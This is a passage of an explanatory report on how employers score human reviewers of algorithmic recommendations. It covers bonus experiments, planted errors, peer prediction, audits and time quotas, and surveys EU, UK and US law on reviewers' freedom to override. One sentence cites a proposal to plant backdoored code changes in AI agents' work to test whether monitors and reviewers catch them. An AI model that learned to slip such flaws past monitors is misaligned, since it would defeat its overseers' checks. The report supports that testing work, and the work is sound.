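| Pay for solving an image correctly | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI's confidence was low, otherwise 3p |
| AI's answer accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Image "solved" with the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
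| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses didn't require disagreement. A participant who chose to solve an image and got it right earned the bonus even if her answer matched the AI's.

The flat bonus made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, but it didn't make them more accurate. Many saw the answer, clicked "solve" and entered the same one. Some must have agreed with it, but others admitted in their comments that they did this for the money. The targeted bonus left less room for copying and seems to have directed people's effort to the images where it was most useful.

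The accuracy gains are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports the overall gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a t-statistic of 5.04, but gives a standardized difference of only 0.09. Between two groups of 60, a difference that small would normally produce a t-statistic of about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance. The analysis gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, and the test seems to have treated those weights as extra participants. By the same calculation, even the gain of about seven points where people beat the AI could be due to chance. The fall in reliance is too large for this problem to matter.

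The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because it made the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay. The flat-bonus group was the least accurate but worked fastest, and got about 17 right. An insurer that has to decide every claim would need more nurses to get the benefit of the targeted bonus.

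In theory, the right bonus equals the effort of working out a case divided by the reviewer's chance of getting it right. If a nurse dislikes reading a file as much as losing 0.2 points and would be right 90 percent of the time, the bonus should be about 0.22 points. A larger bonus would encourage her to work through files that the model handles better than she does. But an employer can't observe this effort, which varies by nurse and by file.

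Only part of this applies to salaried reviewers. The researchers already knew what was in every photograph, but an insurer would have to audit a claim before paying a bonus on it. Holstein and colleagues suggest that such bonuses could work in medical diagnosis and content moderation because employers there log and audit decisions, but they expect more difficulty where people earn a fixed salary. Nurses may also care more about promotion and professional pride than online workers did about a few pence per image.

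A bonus for thinking also doesn't remove the extra work of disagreeing with the AI, such as writing a justification or finding a supervisor. Nobody in the experiment had to do that work. Pay can't give reviewers knowledge they lack, either. Holstein and colleagues cite Ho and others (2015), who found that performance pay raises quality only on tasks where more effort produces better work. That may be why the bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment had no effect.

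### Answering before the forecast appears

The participants could copy the AI's answer because they saw it before deciding whether to solve the image themselves. An insurer could hide the forecast until the nurse has entered her own estimate, as Darapaneni and colleagues recommend. Holstein and colleagues cite Buçinca and others (2021), who found that "cognitive forcing functions," design features that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance.

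Recording the first estimate also makes it possible to tell whether reviewers are missing errors or noticing them and letting them pass. With that record, the manager in the earlier example of silenced reviewers would have seen that the adherence target was preventing 120 corrections.

A nurse can defeat the system by entering 14 days as her first estimate for every patient and then accepting the forecast. If her manager scores first estimates by how close they come to the forecast, she will learn to guess the forecast. The employer would have to score first estimates against ground truth instead, at least for a sample of cases.

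The design also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, because the nurse has to read every file. Hiding the forecast on a random tenth of claims would limit this to about five of her 48 claims a day. But she can tell from a missing forecast that she is being watched more closely, so she may read those five files with unusual care. Her first estimates would then not reliably show how she treats the other 43.

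Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest displaying a range instead of a single figure. If the forecast for the man with the broken hip were 10 to 21 days, the nurse who thinks he needs 21 would not have to override it. But a manager could still set a target for staying close to the middle of the range, and a yes-or-no recommendation can't be shown as a range.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports use a form of seeded error called threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

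In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million threat projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats were also better at catching the real ones. A catch rate on the projections one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

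This is good evidence that planted cases can measure how well people do the actual job. However, the X-ray machines in the study had no automated detection of explosives, so the screeners never saw a recommendation that a bag was safe. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who are good at finding threats would also be willing to contradict a machine.

Judging an individual reviewer takes many planted cases. Suppose an insurer plants 60 wrong forecasts among a nurse's claims and she catches 30 of them. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 13 percentage points, so her true catch rate could be from 37 to 63 percent. If 3 percent of her claims are planted, about the same share as at the airport, collecting those 60 cases takes two months. Narrowing the margin to five points would take more than a year.

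Buser and colleagues found much the same problem. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. On average, a score covering half a year needed 125 projected images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and 481 to reach 0.9, which is ideal when a low score has consequences for the screener. In the last six months of the study, no screener had seen enough images to reach 0.9.

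Pooled results are much more precise. With 60 planted errors for each of 100 nurses, the margin of error for the whole office is just over one percentage point. An insurer could use the pooled result to test whether a new quota makes its staff miss more errors, without punishing any nurse for bad luck.

Reviewers can also learn to recognize planted cases. The airport's catch rates rose over the four years, but this may be because the screeners improved or because they had started to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. In an earlier study at another international airport, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A nurse would soon learn to spot implausible planted forecasts, such as 90 days for a sprained wrist, so it would be better to reuse mistakes that the software has really made.

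A score based only on errors caught would also reward needless overrides, because a nurse who overrides every forecast catches every planted error. The insurer has to include cases where the forecast is known to be right and count how often she changes those. If she misses a planted error, the insurer also has to intercept it before a patient receives a denial letter.

Others have proposed using seeded errors to check human review of AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of their AI agents. The companies would then report the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers caught. The flaws need to be planted throughout because reviewers can't catch mistakes that the software never sends them. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping"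 with deliberately misleading information as an option organizations could consider.

### Can reviewers score one another?

An employer can plant an error only if it knows the right answer. *Peer prediction*, an attempt to do without a known answer, pays people according to how their answers correlate with other people's, as *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) explains. The crudest version rewards two reviewers for giving the same answer, which has the same weakness as scoring AI raters by consensus. Better versions subtract the agreement the two would reach on unrelated cases.

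A scoring scheme can reward careful work without anyone having to know the right answers. Suppose two nurses separately review the same yes-or-no claims, half of which deserve a yes. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82 percent of claims. One nurse's answer on one claim matches her colleague's answer on a different claim 50 percent of the time. Each nurse scores the difference, 32 points. If both stop reading and approve everything, they match 100 percent of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

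This scoring method stops working if both nurses can see a model's recommendation. Suppose the model recommends approving half of the claims and is right 85 percent of the time. If both nurses copy it, they agree on every claim, but their answers on unrelated claims match only half the time, so each scores 50 points.

| | Her colleague reads the files | Her colleague copies the model |
|---|---|---|
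| She reads the files | 32 | 28 |
| She copies the model | 28 | 50 |

If her colleague reads the files, she scores only four points more by reading them too, which may not be worth the effort. If her colleague copies the model, she scores far more by copying it too, and both nurses are then better off than if they had both read the files.

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that when people share a signal that takes little effort to observe, no scheme that uses only their reports, without advance knowledge of how their information is related, can guarantee that careful, honest reporting earns the highest reward. Their example is students who grade one another's essays and can coordinate on something easy to see, such as length or grammatical mistakes. An automated recommendation is an ideal signal for such coordination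 because it appears on every reviewer's screen.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, online workers who copy their answers from a chatbot. Its method looks only at cases where the AI gave the same answer, and subtracts how often two workers match on different cases from how often they match on the same case. Two nurses who copy the model always match on the claims where it said yes, whether the claims are the same or different, so they score zero. Two careful nurses match 82 percent of the time on the same claim and about 66 percent of the time on different claims, so they score 16. An employer is well placed to use this method because it knows which recommendation each reviewer saw.

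But the reward shrinks as the model gets better. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, the careful nurses score only about one point. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for work where human judgment is still the gold standard, which may not be true of an insurer's reviews. A nurse who sensibly defers to a very accurate forecast would earn almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated cheaters to real labeled datasets. It worked best against people who skip the work on some or all of their questions. They conclude that catching a second group, people who do the work and then decide whether to report it honestly, may require a lot of ground truth. A nurse who works out that her patient needs 21 days and then approves 14 belongs to this second group. Reviewers could also coordinate on other easy clues, such as the patient's age on the first page of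 the file. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes a different solution, which pays careful people for also predicting the easy clues that less careful people rely on. All these schemes need at least two people to review the same case, which is affordable for a social media post but expensive for a 300-page medical file.

### Random checks against a trusted answer

Gao and colleagues propose a simpler design, in which a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random selection of the essays. If an essay has a trusted grade, the student reviewing it is rewarded for matching that grade. Otherwise, the student receives a fixed reward. They show that this gives students a stronger incentive to be honest than a large set of peer-prediction schemes, and needs fewer trusted grades. A student can't gain by doing what the other students do, because the other students' grades don't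 affect the reward. The researchers used such a system in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

Employers can do the same with a symmetric audit. The stakes have to be high enough to make reading worthwhile:

(chance of an audit) × (reward for being right) × (improvement in accuracy from reading) > effort of reading

If the nurse is right 90 percent of the time when she reads the file and 85 percent when she accepts the forecast, reading improves her accuracy by only five percentage points. If reading takes the same effort of 0.2 points and one claim in five is audited, she has to earn more than 20 points for a right answer on an audited claim to make reading worthwhile. That reward is a hundred times the effort of reading a file, and even a careful nurse would lose it on one audited claim in ten. Random audits are much more practical for cases where the model is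 weak. If the model is right for only 60 percent of stroke patients and she would be right for 90 percent, a reward of less than four points is enough.

The auditor must decide without seeing the recommendation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 online workers labeled data, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and drew their labels toward the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key for grading the model, its score rose by up to 0.56 on some labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor shouldn't see the nurse's decision either, because she may defer to it.

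An employer can audit overrides more often than agreements if it corrects for the difference in audit rates. Suppose an office makes 950 agreements and 50 overrides, and auditors check every override and one agreement in ten. They find ten wrong overrides and eight wrong agreements. Those eight represent about 80 wrong agreements across the office, compared with ten wrong overrides.

The same correction would make one mistaken agreement count ten times as much as one mistaken override in a nurse's quality score. That is fair on average, but a single audit that happens to catch a mistaken agreement could sharply lower her score for the month. For scoring individuals, auditing agreements and overrides at the same rate is better.

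### Giving credit for the time

Rewarding reviewers for being right won't help a nurse who has no time to override a recommendation. Requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement equalizes the paperwork, but equalizing the time is harder. Croydon's visa officers got around a similar requirement by using a template.

The doctor in the earlier example needs four minutes to sign a prepared denial and 24 minutes to investigate one that looks wrong, and one in six looks wrong. Cigna's formula divided the time credited by the time worked. The table shows her score under three ways of crediting her time.

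| Time credited | She investigates every doubtful case | She investigates none |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes for every case | 55% | 100% |
| 7 minutes 20 seconds for every case | 100% | 183% |
| 4 minutes, or 24 if she investigates | 100% | 100% |

The quota in the middle row allows exactly enough time, on average, for careful work. But a doctor who skips the investigations still gets a much better score. Even a generous quota doesn't remove the temptation to skip them if the employer rewards speed beyond it, but capping the score at 100 percent would.

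Crediting the time for each investigation gives the two doctors equal scores without a cap. But a doctor could claim 24 minutes for cases she never investigated and score 183 percent. An employer could instead base the credit on something the doctor doesn't control, such as the length of the file or the number of illnesses the patient has. Giving extra time only when she overrides would reward her for disagreeing.

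### Who does this already?

Airports come closest to large-scale use of an incentive that neither rewards nor penalizes overrides, since screeners are scored on whether they find planted threats. But the screeners in the airport study had no recommendation to override. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that it sets no acceptance targets for its immigration tool, but the absence of targets does not by itself reward reviewers for being right. Facebook's contractors audited moderators at random, but compared their decisions with an auditor's opinion instead of ground truth.

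The accounts of Cigna, naviHealth and Centrelink don't describe anything like an override-neutral scheme. Some insurer or agency may still have one, because news reports, inquiries and lawsuits focus on failures and are unlikely to cover an employer that has solved the problem. Employers have had advice along these lines since at least 2019, when the ICO said reviewers should be confident they won't be penalized for overriding an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

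An employer that already audits its reviewers could try the best-supported of these designs without buying new software. It would have to choose the files to audit at random, hide the automated recommendation and the reviewer's decision from the auditor, and stop counting disagreement with the recommendation as an error in itself.

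## Does the law require that reviewers be free to override?

Laws on human review usually require that reviewers have the authority to change the software's answer, but few protect them from punishment for using it. Case managers at naviHealth could approve more days than the algorithm forecast, but former employees said that those who missed the length-of-stay target risked their jobs.

To compare the laws, suppose an employer in each jurisdiction told its reviewers to stay within 1 percent of an algorithm's forecast, as naviHealth did in 2023, and disciplined anyone who missed that target because they overrode the algorithm too often.

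| Law | Applies from | Does the reviewer need authority to override? | Does it forbid punishing her for overriding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | May 2018 | Yes, or the decision counts as automated | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not expressly |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 (EU) | National laws due by December 2, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
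| UK GDPR, Article 22A | February 2026 | Yes, or the decision counts as automated | No, but the regulator's guidance opposes it |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rule (US) | January 2024 | Not addressed | No |
| SB 1120 (California) | January 2025 | A clinician must make any medical denial | No |
| Privacy regulations (California) | January 2027 | Yes, or the decision counts as automated | No |

### When does a human decision count as automated?

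Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organization may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

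A company can avoid these restrictions by having an employee make the decision, so their effect depends largely on what that employee has to do. Binns and Gallo, in *Automated Decision Making*, summarized the guidance from European regulators and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Under that guidance, a reviewer must not routinely apply the recommendation, must weigh it against all the other available information, and must have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

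A nurse with a 1 percent target could formally pass most of this test. She is competent, she reads the notes, and no rule stops her from approving another week. But if the penalty for missing the target keeps her from acting on what she reads, it's hard to say she has real influence over the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled on December 7, 2023 that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

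Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without legal protection, because the lender could say that its own employee had decided and the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything. naviHealth's arrangement with insurers such as Humana is somewhat similar, since one company produced the forecast and another paid for the care.

A written target of 1 percent would be good evidence that an insurer draws strongly on its forecasts. The insurer's best reply would be that the target applies to a group of patients, so the nurse can depart from any one forecast as long as the group's total stays within the target. That reply is weaker if she has 27 patients and a margin of four and a half days across all of them. Still, the judgment concerned a credit score, and the court didn't decide how performance targets affect a reviewer's independence.

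Even if the patient won, the court might not have to forbid the target. It could find that the forecast had made the decision and that the insurer needed one of the legal grounds for automated decisions. This would be a serious problem for a health insurer, because Article 22 is stricter about health data, and a contract with the patient isn't a sufficient ground for using such data. An employer making less sensitive decisions might be able to keep the target and stop claiming that a person decides.

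### Dutch guidance on time and independence

The SCHUFA judgment alarmed the Dutch government, which uses software to select tax returns and benefit applications for checking. In April 2024 the state secretary for taxation asked the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), whether this was still lawful. The AP answered in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that agencies could use such tools if meaningful human intervention followed.

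This answer is sensible only if the official who opens a flagged file is free to close it again. The tax authority's childcare scandal showed how much damage a flag can do when officials have little discretion about what comes next. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has since asked the tax authority for a plan. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* sets conditions for selecting people by software without a specific law. These include investigating and dealing with the risk of discrimination, then checking periodically whether it occurs anyway.

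The AP also wrote guidance on what makes intervention meaningful. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), in March 2025 and published the final version that July. The draft quotes a complaint that the scarcity of court precedents makes the task harder, which suggests that the law does not offer a precise test.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm used. A nurse who approves 14 days because 14 is on the screen would not meet that requirement. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the guidance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recognizes that a lack of time can affect a reviewer's decision. On this view, having a "reject" button isn't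 enough to prove that an organization's reviewers are independent.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the draft also covered ways to check human review, including counting how often reviewers reject the software's output and planting misleading data. The AP would learn more from planting data, since a low rejection rate can result from either careful or careless review.

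If a Dutch insurer adopted the 1 percent target, a patient's lawyer could draw heavily on this guidance. But the guidance interprets Article 22 and does not make penalizing a reviewer a separate offense, so the lawyer would still have to show that the target had left the patient without a meaningful human decision.

### What would the AI Act add?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing a system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

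EU lawmakers have deferred these duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties will apply to many of the decisions that welfare agencies, border authorities and employers make with AI, but not to every forecast that affects someone's life. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for healthcare. It also includes AI that health insurers use to assess risk and set prices, but it doesn't obviously include a private insurer's forecast of how long a patient needs care.

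If the Act covered the system, the builder could satisfy its part by including a working override button. Whether the employer had satisfied Article 26 would be harder to decide, because it would have told the nurse she had authority to override and then disciplined her for using it. A court could reasonably conclude that she lacked the necessary support, or that she had no authority because she couldn't safely use it.

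But the employer could answer that it trained her, gave her the time to read files and never blocked an override. It could add that managers have always judged employees on results. Neither article mentions performance targets, dismissal or pay, so a reviewer would rely on a generous reading of "authority" and "support."

### Protection for people who overrule a platform

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is much more explicit. It covers digital labor platforms, such as companies that assign deliveries or taxi rides through an app. Their software may decide which driver gets a job, how much the job pays and whether to suspend someone's account.

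Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee these decisions. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions." The article also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

Suppose a platform's software recommends suspending 1,000 drivers for fraud. A manager tells the employee reviewing the files to agree with the software at least 99 percent of the time, which allows her ten overrides. She concludes that 60 of the drivers did nothing wrong and keeps their accounts open, so the manager gives her a written warning. The warning is a disciplinary measure for doing what Article 10 says she must have the authority to do. A smaller raise would probably be adverse treatment too.

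It is less clear whether the platform could lawfully set the target if it did nothing to reviewers who missed it. The text protects overseers from adverse treatment, and showing a number on a dashboard may not count as adverse treatment. The number could still influence a reviewer who suspected that her manager would remember it when deciding promotions.

Article 10 also doesn't address bad overrides. Its protection doesn't depend on the reviewer being right, which is sensible, since she would otherwise have to be certain before she dared to disagree. But a platform must be able to discipline a reviewer who reinstates obvious fraudsters without opening the file. It could argue that it was disciplining her for not doing the job. Auditing her agreements and overrides by the same standard would make that argument much more convincing than citing her agreement rate.

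She might have trouble proving her case. Under the directive, platform workers who believe the company dismissed them for exercising their rights can demand the reasons in writing. If they establish facts that suggest they were dismissed for that reason, the company generally has to prove otherwise. That provision is written for people who perform platform work, such as drivers, and doesn't mention the employees who oversee the software. An overseer may have to rely on whatever her country's employment law offers.

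Breaches of the directive's articles on algorithmic management, including Article 10, can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is the GDPR's upper limit for serious infringements. But data protection authorities supervise these articles only on data protection matters, and a dispute over a warning to an employee may belong with a labor inspectorate or a court.

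The National Law Review notes that the directive, like the AI Act, requires competence, training and authority, but goes further in other respects, such as requiring an evaluation at least every two years. For reviewers, the bigger difference is that the directive protects them from punishment. EU countries have until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law.

The directive covers automated decisions about people who work through a platform, so it wouldn't help an insurer's nurse, a visa officer or a content moderator employed by a contractor. But the sentence that protects overseers doesn't seem specific to platform work, and lawmakers could copy it into other laws almost unchanged.

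### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026 and aren't retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament put the same test into the law enforcement rules, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

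The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. Discretion matters here because a target that limits how often a reviewer can override recommendations can take away most of her discretion while leaving her authority intact.

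The ICO disagreed with employers who told it that people were making their hiring decisions because managers reviewed the scores that software gave to applicants. In one of its case studies, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before clicking the button to reject them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated.

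This means that one reviewer can make a human decision about one candidate and an automated decision about the next. The same reasoning would be awkward for an employer with a 1 percent target. Suppose a nurse uses up her margin on two patients who need extra days, then follows the forecast for a third who needs them just as much. She exercised judgment in the first two cases. In the third, the forecast and the target left her with nothing to decide, so the ICO might regard that decision as automated. (The ICO's report is about recruitment and doesn't discuss adherence targets.)

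The ICO's clearest statement on penalties, first made in 2019 and repeated in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), is that reviewers must be "confident that they will not be penalised" for overriding an AI system. In the guidance, the ICO adds that policies and training can't create this confidence without a supportive culture. It also tells organizations to give staff the right "authority, incentives and support" to override the system where necessary.

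An employer that disciplined reviewers for missing a 1 percent target would be ignoring this advice. It would also be creating evidence against itself, because the ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't demonstrate that they have really assessed its output. The regulator might see a reason to investigate in the same 99 percent agreement rate that a manager might present to the board as a success.

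In its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task, and to log overrides with the reasons for each. If organizations ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees, the log itself will add to the burden of overriding. Under the 2023 guidance, reviewers should be able to explain why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, which avoids this problem.

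None of this requires a UK employer to let reviewers override anything. The ICO says employers can choose between meaningful human involvement and automated decisions with safeguards. Those safeguards include telling people about the decision, letting them contest it and providing human intervention if they ask. An employer that wants its staff to follow the software could stop claiming that they review its output and offer the safeguards instead.

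The 2025 Act made that choice easier. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as saying the Act changed the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards." Under the old rules, an employer whose reviewers rubber-stamped the software's recommendations risked breaking a general ban. Now it risks having to provide safeguards it hadn't planned for, which is a weaker reason to protect reviewers who disagree. The rules remain tighter for sensitive information such as health data, where the employer needs explicit consent or another specific ground.

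Under the new arrangement, an applicant knows that a machine rejected her and can challenge the decision, which is better than believing that a manager read her answers. But the reviewer who hears the challenge needs to be free to disagree with the software. If the employer also scores that reviewer on how often she upholds the software's decisions, her review will be a rubber stamp too.

The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new articles, on March 31 and was still consulting on it in June. It plans to follow this with a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would be a good place to state whether a reviewer with an adherence target can be meaningfully involved.

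### Medicare looks at the patient

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, so a patient or employee has to rely on industry-specific rules. Since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage rule has required insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual's circumstances.

Medicare's regulators said in a February 6, 2024 memo that insurers may use an algorithm to assist with a decision, but may not base the decision on "a larger data set" instead of the patient's own history, doctor's advice and care notes. Senator Blumenthal's 2025 letter for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes the memo.

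This rule protects the patient directly. If a medical director ended a man's stay because the forecast was 14 days, without considering that he couldn't climb his stairs, the denial would be unlawful even if no one had a target. But the rule applies to one coverage decision at a time, so a manager could keep the 1 percent target and comply on paper by having a doctor record an individual reason for each denial. The patient would have to show that the target had determined the result in his case.

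The rule does not protect the case manager. If she recommends extra days that Medicare would cover and then receives a warning for missing her target, the patient may have received the right care, so Medicare may have no unlawful denial to act on. The rule also began to apply a year too late to cover naviHealth's 2023 target.

In December 2024, Medicare's regulators proposed further "guardrails" on AI and more detailed reporting by insurers. The Trump administration left both out of the final rule it announced in April 2025. The guardrails were mainly about treating patients equitably whether a person or a machine handled their case, so they probably wouldn't have stopped an employer from setting an adherence target. The loss of the reporting proposal may matter more, because outsiders could have used the reports to notice a sudden rise in denials and ask what had changed.

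### State laws on insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, applies to state-regulated health insurers. An insurer's software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on group data. The software may not replace a healthcare provider's judgment, and only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

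nH Predict would arguably meet the requirement about group data, because it takes in a patient's diagnoses and abilities before comparing him with others. The rule about who decides would be no obstacle either, since doctors already made naviHealth's denials. The lawmakers were trying to stop software from taking over a doctor's decision. They didn't address an employer that leaves the decision with the doctor and marks her down for disagreeing.

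Other states have used wording that might help a reviewer more. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical denial personally, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor whose bonus depends on staying within 1 percent of a forecast may not be exercising independent judgment. But the requirement covers medical directors, and naviHealth's target was among the personal goals of its case managers, who decide what the doctor hears about.

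Texas went further in September 2025 by prohibiting the use of an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly." If managers discipline staff for exceeding a forecast, a patient could argue that the forecast partly made every later denial. An insurer would answer that the software only informed a human decision, and the result would depend on how a court interpreted "partly."

None of these state laws would have settled the matter for naviHealth's patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The judge in the UnitedHealth lawsuit dismissed several of the families' claims for the same reason.

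California's privacy regulations take a more general approach, similar to the GDPR's. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must tell people about it and in many cases let them opt out. These duties apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

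A lender could therefore give its staff training, full files and written authority to overrule the software, and then set a 1 percent target for overrides. An applicant could argue that a reviewer who will lose her job for changing decisions doesn't have the authority to change them. That is a reasonable reading of "authority", but the regulations don't require the lender to disclose how it scores reviewers, so the applicant would probably never learn that he could make this argument.

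### Enforcement so far

No regulator or court is known to have punished an organization because of the targets or workload it gave its reviewers. The closest case on workload is in UK hiring, where the ICO found that employers couldn't consistently show how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. The ICO told employers to provide either safeguards or meaningful human involvement in every decision, and reported no fines. Its *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) again noted evidence that organizations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

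The shortage of cases doesn't prove that reviewers are free to disagree. Most of these laws give rights to the person affected by the decision, who seldom sees the reviewer's performance plan. The reviewer sees it every month, but she generally has no right under these laws to complain about it unless she works on a labor platform.

To test the question, a regulator could ask an employer for its targets, time quotas and disciplinary records along with its override log. The judge in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth has already ordered the company to produce records of that kind. But the surviving claims concern the company's promises to members that clinicians would make the decisions, so even a victory for the families wouldn't establish that an employer is forbidden to penalize a clinician for disagreeing with an algorithm.
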